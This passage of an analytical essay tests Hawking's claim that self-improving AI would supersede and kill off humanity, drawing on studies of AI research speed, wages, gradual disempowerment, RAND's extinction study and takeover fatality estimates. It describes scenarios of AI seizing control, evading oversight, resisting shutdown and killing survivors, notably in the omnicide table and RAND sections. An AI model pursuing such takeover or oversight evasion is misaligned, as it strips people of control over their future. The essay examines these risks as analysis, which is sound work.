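The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a human. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

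The quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration, so the models were reaching good answers sooner but the answers themselves were not improving as quickly. The test was also easier than real research because every problem came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

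They also looked for original ideas by using an AI to classify 540 of the models' official solutions. None contained a component that was missing from the existing literature, and neither did another 1,600 or so experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts' solutions contained no such inventions either. Forty hours may be too short for anyone to invent something new, so the result can't show whether models can only recombine what people have already discovered, or whether they are less inventive than people.

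A researcher also has to decide which problems are worth solving, which TasteVal did not test. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human researchers first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also packed several training runs into one experiment and rarely gave up on an idea partway through, whereas the humans usually changed one thing at a time. Newer models did keep making progress for longer. 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts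 still improved after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

Bishop borrows a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a little nearer the moon, but climbing higher trees will never take it there. Better experiments on small, well-defined problems might be similar progress, if research at a leading company depends on judgements that the models can't make. But if METR is right about Anthropic, the comparison is less convincing, because models with these weaknesses have already made research there much faster, with people supplying the missing judgement.

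### Forecasts and what remains speculative

How soon AI might overtake people depends on whether faster AI progress leads to still faster progress. If it does, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She also argues that, unless computing power grows faster, just maintaining the present pace will require more and more help from AI, because easy ideas run out sooner while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before.

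Davidson treats the full automation of AI research and an intelligence explosion as separate questions. METR's assessment moved him strongly towards expecting automation soon but only moderately towards expecting an explosion. He is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, seems to be.

These forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about the feedback loop. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the probability of runaway acceleration from better research taste alone rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in a company's largest projects as it does on a single chip. Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. METR's study of Anthropic changed both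 Davidson's and Cotra's views, so their agreement that progress is speeding up is weaker evidence than if each had studied a different company.

AI's ability to help build better AI is no longer speculative, so the second step of Hawking's chain is quite likely if "redesign" means AI doing research on its successors, even with people directing the work. Hoorn and Tuinhof's objection still counts against the claim that an AI outside human control would choose to do this research, because the evidence comes from models that companies had put to work on it. The objection also counts against "an ever increasing rate". Even if AI has doubled the pace of research once, λ may be smaller than β, and Davidson expects that full automation would still make progress two to three times as fast if there were no further acceleration.

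## Would humans be superseded?

Hawking argued that a self-redesigning AI would supersede people because "slow biological evolution" would leave them unable to compete. Hoorn and Tuinhof object that this doesn't necessarily follow, because humans and AI might coexist peacefully and collaborate. But "supersede" can mean outperforming people, replacing them at work or taking away their power over the future, and any of these can happen without the others. Most owners of football clubs are worse at football than every player they employ, but they still control the club. Pensioners no longer work, but they still vote and own property. Medieval serfs worked all their lives and had little say in anything.

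Hawking's chain shifts between these meanings of "superseded." His reason, that people couldn't compete, supports only the claim that AI would outperform them. The next step, in which superseded humans die out, is believable only if they have lost the power to protect themselves. This kind of shift in meaning, called equivocation, can make an invalid argument look valid. To repair the chain, Hawking needs to add the premise that an AI that outperforms people will take away their power. Someone might be 95% sure that a self-redesigning AI would outperform people but see only a 30% chance that they would then lose their power. For that person, the repaired link, which requires both, has a probability of about 29%.

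### Whether AI would outperform people

People adapt mainly through culture, tools and institutions, not genes. Hawking (1996) made this point himself in the lecture *Life in the Universe*. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by about one bit a year since our ancestors diverged from the apes, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. New books in English added about 100 billion bits a year. He thought most of this was "garbage", but that useful knowledge still grew at least millions of times faster than the information in DNA.

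His BBC answer left this out, so its comparison with biological evolution is incomplete. But the lecture also contains a better version of the argument. The brains that have to absorb this knowledge have hardly changed, and someone reading a book a day would need about 15,000 years to finish a national library. People cope by specialising and working together in universities, companies and governments.

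These institutions may still be too slow. If AI's time horizon kept doubling at the pace METR measured, it would grow about 1,000-fold in three years, roughly the time a student takes to finish one degree. People can use AI to speed up their institutions, but then AI takes over the parts of the work that people did too slowly.

Some of Hawking's critics thought AI would never supersede humans. Ahlstrom, in *Stephen Hawking's warning on end of the human race is wrong*, called creativity "the preserve of the human mind". *We won't ever be silicon slaves, insists an AI expert* argued that computers would never replicate all human cognitive faculties. Even if that is true, AI may not need all of them to supersede humans. Tractors replaced horses on farms even though they can't find their own way home, as horses can.

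Mathematics is now the clearest case of AI outperforming people at creative work. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

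People still work in the field, though. Terence Tao (2026) reported that in November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI heavily to prove that the speeds can become infinite even without an outside force. Hoorn and Tuinhof had this kind of collaboration in mind. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof.

### Merging with machines

People might keep up with AI by changing themselves. Hawking considered genetic engineering, but told the Financial Times that it would take about 18 years to bring any benefit, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months (Oxford Martin School, *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*). At that rate, speed and memory would each double 12 times, increasing about 4,000-fold, before anyone benefited.

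Implants that connect the brain to a computer could be quicker, since people might upgrade them as often as their phones. But the biological brain is still a problem. If the implanted AI waits for the brain to approve each decision, the brain limits its speed, and an AI with no person attached will be faster. If it doesn't wait, the AI makes the decisions, and its owner is in much the same position as someone who follows an adviser they cannot check.

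Upgrades would also divide people. In the 1996 lecture, Hawking predicted that genetically improved humans would redesign themselves "at an ever-increasing rate", while unimproved humans "won't be able to compete" and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". He used almost the same words about AI 18 years later. He also foresaw in the lecture that self-designing machines might eventually replace DNA-based life, and he treated them as a convenient way to reach other stars. Hawking had therefore set out much of the argument without sounding alarmed, which counts against Hoorn and Tuinhof's suggestion that he built it to justify a fear of AI.

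### The argument from comparative advantage

Being worse than AI at everything would not by itself put people out of work. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or make 2 repairs. In the time each takes to make one repair, the AI could have written two reports, but the person only half a report. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs, because the person gives up less to make one.

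Both sides can gain from trade. If the person spends an hour making 2 repairs and swaps them for 3 reports, they get 3 reports instead of the 1 they could have written in that hour. The AI's owner gives 3 reports for repairs that would have taken the AI 2.4 minutes, in which time it could have written 4 reports.

But those 2.4 minutes also limit the person's wage. They are 4% of an hour, so nobody has a reason to pay a person more for an hour of repairs than 4% of the price of an hour of AI. That limit is $20 if an hour of AI costs $500, and $2 if it costs $50. Someone who needs $3 an hour to survive could not live on repairs once the price of an hour of AI fell below $75.

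Cheap AI would make repairs and reports cheaper, which would help people as customers. Food and housing are a bigger problem, because they require land and energy that the owners of AI may also want.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more general version of this limit by modelling artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a technology that can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. In this model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. That share can shrink without wages falling. If total wages stayed the same while the economy grew 100-fold, a labour share of 60% would shrink to 0.6%. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo also suggests that much of today's work may never be automated, because the computing power will have more important uses.

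How much people could earn therefore depends on the price of AI. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that this price might stay high because computing power is limited. In one of its examples, a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI as a doctor would produce $1,000 less than using it as an engineer, so the human keeps the job.

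This argument works only while there is enough $2,000 engineering work to occupy all the AI. The price of computing power depends on the least valuable job for which people still use it. If companies build more computers than the engineering work needs, the extra ones will go to medicine. Noahpinion replies that a richer society will always find valuable new uses for AI, but admits that the argument can fail if AI competes with people for energy. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once motor vehicles arrived, people found better uses for the land and labour that horses required. The essay therefore recommends limiting how much land and energy data centres can take.

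Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, shows how scarce land could push wages down, using a standard formula for an economy's output:

> Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

Suppose output is Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where A is technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is a × Y / L. Let a be 0.6, b be 0.3 and c be 0.1. If AI multiplies labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6% of their old level. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall only to about 50%, and doubling A would restore them.

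Barnett expects better technology to support wages for many years, but not forever, because it will eventually reach physical limits. He guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance that they do within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

Physical work may last longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that seeing, moving and handling objects can take far more computing power than mathematics does. If automating essential physical tasks stays expensive enough, people could keep doing them and keep a positive share of income for a long time.

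### Jobs and wages in 2026

The evidence that AI is already replacing workers is suggestive but mixed. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and AI is a possible cause, according to the report.

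The timing counts against AI as the explanation, because white-collar employment was already falling in 2023, when AI could do little office work without supervision. Employers had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made expansion more expensive. AI may have become a more important cause since then, but comparing employment with its old trend cannot show how much each factor contributed.

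Workers' share of income has also fallen. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (International Business Times, 2026, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they made up less than half. The share would fall if AI were replacing workers, but also if unions weakened or profits rose at a few very large companies. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should also be rising unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the increase at 2.1% over the year, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

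Gallup (2026) found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. This suggests that AI has not yet changed most jobs much, although a survey of employees leaves out people who lost a job to it or were never hired.

Optimists and pessimists about jobs contradict each other less often than they seem to. When Koçak and colleagues paired opposing conclusions from podcast interviews, only 37% of the pairs on employment were truly incompatible, compared with 82% on existential risk. For example, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs, but disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people and whether the economy will adjust without government help.

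### Losing power without a takeover

If people lose their jobs to AI, they could eventually lose power too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Governments funded by oil, for example, depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders to attack a crowd, so a ruler with automated forces would have less to fear from being unpopular.

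In this scenario, companies and governments hand over decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind, so no AI has to seize power. Human engineers can supply the improvements, so AI doesn't have to redesign itself either. A reply to Hawking in The Conversation had already warned that people were delegating more and more responsibility to machines, and that some systems might become too fast to correct or even switch off.

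People could also lose their power peacefully. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the countries around them. Human culture might likewise flourish while AI made most of the important decisions. Humans and AI would then coexist peacefully, as in Hoorn and Tuinhof's account, but people would have lost their power over the future.

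Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. For example, if the state replaced lost wages with payments funded by AI, citizens would depend on the state for their income when it no longer needed their taxes.

The main criticism is that people would still own the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that, if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI invest it for them. Most people might lose their influence, but a small group would gain it. If AI did what its owners wanted, the few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies could ask it whether they were about to lose control and agree to prevent this. The essay's estimate is that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues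 that people should have time to respond, since the process would be gradual.

Ownership on paper may not mean control. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say over what it collects or how the government spends the money. An owner who cannot understand what an AI-run company is doing might become a similar figurehead. But the way English kings lost power was closer to a takeover than to a gradual loss of influence. Parliament's side fought a war against Charles I and executed him, and his son James II lost the throne in a revolution.

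The criticism gives good reason to doubt that every human would lose power. That is little comfort to someone with no job and no shares, but it matters for Hawking's chain because a small group that stayed in charge could still protect human life.

Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity*, that scenarios of gradual decline include pressures that reinforce a danger but leave out those that would slow it, such as political conflict. What people expect can also change what happens, as when a rumour that a healthy bank is failing ruins it because everyone withdraws their money. Fear of AI could instead help prevent the feared outcome, if people who expected to lose power organised to keep it. It could also make matters worse, if countries raced to build AI for fear that another would get there first.

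### What would show a loss of power

None of the 2026 figures on jobs or income shows that people are losing power to AI. When wages fall as a share of income, the money goes mainly to the owners of companies, who are also people. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues want economists to measure AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major business decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether democratic procedures still influence what governments do.

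Some of these measures could rise while people remained in charge. A company might let AI choose all its suppliers, then return to human buyers the following month. Attempts to take decisions back would therefore be better evidence of who is in charge. Suppose a government wanted its officials to assess taxes again after years of leaving the job to AI. If nobody still knew how, or if companies that depended on the system could block the change, people would have lost power over taxation even though no AI had resisted them.

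## Would being superseded mean extinction?

Hawking never explained how humans would die out after being superseded and losing their power over the future. Hoorn and Tuinhof suggest that they might survive to "merely serve" the machines, or that AI might protect them. Other critics add that killing everyone would be extremely hard because about eight billion people are spread across the planet.

### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

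*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that warnings about AI often conflate. In an extinction, no living human remains. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In a permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and even prosperous, but they have permanently lost any real influence over the future. By these definitions, a disaster that killed seven billion people would not be an extinction, and the ruin of every government would not be an irreversible collapse if the survivors' descendants could rebuild.

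These differences are hard to see when writers use terms loosely. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. They propose keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction, a narrower sense than Carlsmith's.

Christiano's warning in Toronto was about a takeover, which need not kill everyone. Replying to Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had estimated around a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI took over, about half of the people now alive would die on average, with a 25% chance that it would kill everyone within 300 years. Someone who accepted both the 25% figure and Christiano's 10% chance of a takeover in the next year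 would see a 2.5% chance of a takeover in that year that leads to extinction, and a 7.5% chance of one that some people survive but are no longer in charge.

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities of their own, but they show how the pieces fit together:

> P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here an existential outcome is any of the three, and Q is the chance of avoiding all of them after AI has caused a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a catastrophe, Q is 90%, and there is a 5% chance that people lose power gradually, without any disaster. The total existential risk is then 7%, and most of it involves no mass death. To find the risk of extinction, we would still have to estimate how often a catastrophe leaves nobody alive. The paper contains no new data, so it is useful mainly as a list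 of the steps that anyone predicting extinction has to justify.

### Why indifference might be enough

The best case for the last link is the human fragility argument, which doesn't require an AI that wants anyone dead. People need breathable air, liquid water and food, and they tolerate only a narrow range of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Most of the states that the Earth could be in would therefore kill us. Machines can work on the sea floor or on Mars, where people survive only with the help of machines. An AI that transformed the planet at least as much as humanity has, in a way that nobody could stop, would probably leave it in a state that would kill us, unless people had worked hard to make the AI safe.

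Any single change may be unlikely to kill everyone, but there are many ways to go wrong. If each of those six conditions had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be 47%. They probably aren't independent, though, since an AI that kept the air breathable would probably look after the water too, and one that ignored the air might ignore everything else. The argument also treats the result of the AI's work rather like a planet chosen at random, but the AI would start from a habitable Earth, and people would have trained it, perhaps well enough for it to care about them a little. The argument makes a convincing case that human survival would need some deliberate effort, but it does not show how much would be enough.

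Soares gives two reasons why an indifferent AI would not simply leave people alone. The first is that it could take the energy in plants and animals as well as the Sun's. The second is that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. The AI could stop people from building a rival without killing them, but Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than watching them all. One commenter replied that an AI with that much power could easily assign several AI guards to every person.

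Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe how AI could lead to "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. They classify these events by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and illustrate each class with a story:

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and politics, machines take over the farmland, and people starve |
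| States | Automated defences turn border conflicts into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their governments, and one company releases a pathogen |
| Individuals | A small group plans a worldwide attack with the help of AI |
| AI | AI systems seize control, build an economy that doesn't need people, and then kill the survivors |

An event counts as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people and the killing spread. The five classes cover every possible case, but that doesn't show how likely any of them is. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as dangers to prevent, not as forecasts. In three of the five, humans start the killing, so AI could contribute to extinction without first superseding anyone. Only the first and last stories clearly follow Hawking's chain. The words "almost all" also matter, because a species can recover from a small number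 of survivors.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested the claim that people are too numerous and adaptable for AI to wipe out. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Working with an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

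The RAND team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. It concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched every nuclear weapon. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

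The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

RAND concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction in these ways:

1. It would have to aim at extinction.
2. It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants.
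3. It would have to persuade people to help and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep running without people to maintain it.

The study is good evidence that none of these three methods would kill everyone by accident. It is much weaker evidence against the human fragility argument, which concerns what an AI's ordinary projects might do to the planet over decades or centuries, once nobody can stop them. Such an AI could cause extinction without intending to. Three scenarios also can't cover everything a superintelligence might think of.

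RAND's most important finding is probably that an AI would have to keep running without people after wiping them out, because this applies to an indifferent AI as much as to a murderous one. An AI that killed everyone now would soon lose its electricity, but this dependence protects people only until robots can run the power stations and chip factories.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that won control in a similar way would have as long as it liked to meet RAND's other conditions.

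The example supports the claim that taking control can require far less killing than causing extinction. Most of the Dutch survived the occupation, but the occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Once people could no longer protect themselves, their survival depended largely on what the occupiers wanted.

RAND also acknowledges that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe humans out if they happened now.

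AI probably can't do any of this yet. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. OpenAI's agents broke into computers in July, but running power stations and factories with no human help would be far harder.

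### Whether AI would spare people

People could survive by serving AI only as long as it needed something they could do. Comparative advantage might keep them useful for a time, but Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would gain more by building a more productive partner with the matter and energy that people use.

Protection could last longer, because even a very weak preference for keeping people alive might be enough. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would slow an AI's expansion by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain it only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment. An AI that cared about people as much as people care about the environment would spare them.

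Greenblatt uses the same idea to reach his estimate. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared about them or because some other power, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for doing so. He thinks a slight motive would fail to save people about 20% of the time, which gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After some smaller adjustments, he estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone. Violence during the takeover and an active wish to kill people account for most of the remaining 10 percentage points of his estimate.

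A slight motive to spare people might not save them if an AI were impatient, or if several AI systems were competing and any that slowed down to spare people would lose. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. In a war, one side could lose nearly everything by delaying a few days, even though the delay would barely change what all the systems together could eventually obtain.

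Greenblatt's result depends heavily on his 85% chance that AI would care at least a little. One reader of his notes found the reasoning sensible but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. With 12% in place of 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from about 70% to about 10%. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between these figures, because they are guesses about the preferences of a system that does not exist.

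A small share of an enormous total can also be a lot. If AI had to give up one galaxy in a billion to spare the Earth, it would lose perhaps a hundred billion stars. A slight preference for human survival would outweigh that loss only if one more galaxy mattered very little to an AI that already had so many, as another $10 matters very little to a billionaire. An AI that valued its billionth galaxy as much as its first would not give it up for so slight a preference.

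Soares also doubts that a slight preference would be for the right thing. He thinks that making AI care about people even a little is almost as hard as giving it good goals in general. An AI that liked something roughly human might replace us with a version it liked better. Greenblatt adds that an AI with only a weak motive to preserve people might keep them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. People would survive, but with far less protection than Hoorn and Tuinhof seem to have had in mind.

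### Species that humans displaced

The history of other species under human rule offers examples for both sides. Passenger pigeons once numbered in the billions, but hunting and deforestation had wiped them out by 1914. Rats and crows thrive in cities although few people want them there. Farmers keep about a billion cattle for meat, milk and leather. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and people keep many of the remaining ones for pleasure.

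Cattle illustrate the suggestion that humans might survive by serving AI, but Soares expects their numbers to collapse too if laboratories learn to grow meat more cheaply. He accepts the comparison between the remaining horses and humans protected by AI, but replies that such protection depends on making AI fond of people, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

We can't get a probability by counting these cases, because the result depends on which species we include. Nearly all farm animal species have survived, but hardly any of the large flightless birds of remote islands have. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects several reference classes, or groups of comparable past cases, for superhuman AI, but acknowledges that such AI is "in a real sense unprecedented".

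Humans need roughly the same air, water and temperatures as other mammals, so in keeping the planet habitable for themselves they have kept it habitable for many other species. A machine that can work on Mars doesn't need those conditions, so the survival of those species is less reassuring than it looks. However, unlike passenger pigeons, which had no say in what humans would be like, people can still decide what kind of AI to build, or whether to build it at all.

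The comparison shows that a more capable species can destroy another without hating it, that a large population does not guarantee survival, and that extinction is not the only possible result.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences, and received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those it contacted. Respondents to one question gave a median probability of 5% to future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

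Because the question combined extinction with disempowerment, someone who answered 5% might have thought extinction much less likely than that. The wording also seems to have affected the answers. When the survey asked a different group about the same outcomes, but only if they resulted from people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%. This is inconsistent, because the first question included all of those cases and others. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine.

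The response rate was 15%, so the results could also misrepresent researchers as a whole. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, or less likely because they were too busy. The survey also took place before AI began solving famous mathematical problems and speeding up AI research, so the same people might answer differently now.

Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would be weak evidence about this link. They know how to build AI, but whether people would survive a takeover also depends on how well isolated communities could feed themselves, how soon machines could run an economy alone, and what goals an AI unlike any yet built would pursue. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and that his team doubted such figures were useful for policy. Forecasters can't check estimates of human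 extinction against hundreds of past outcomes and learn from their errors, as weather forecasters can when they predict a 10% chance of rain.
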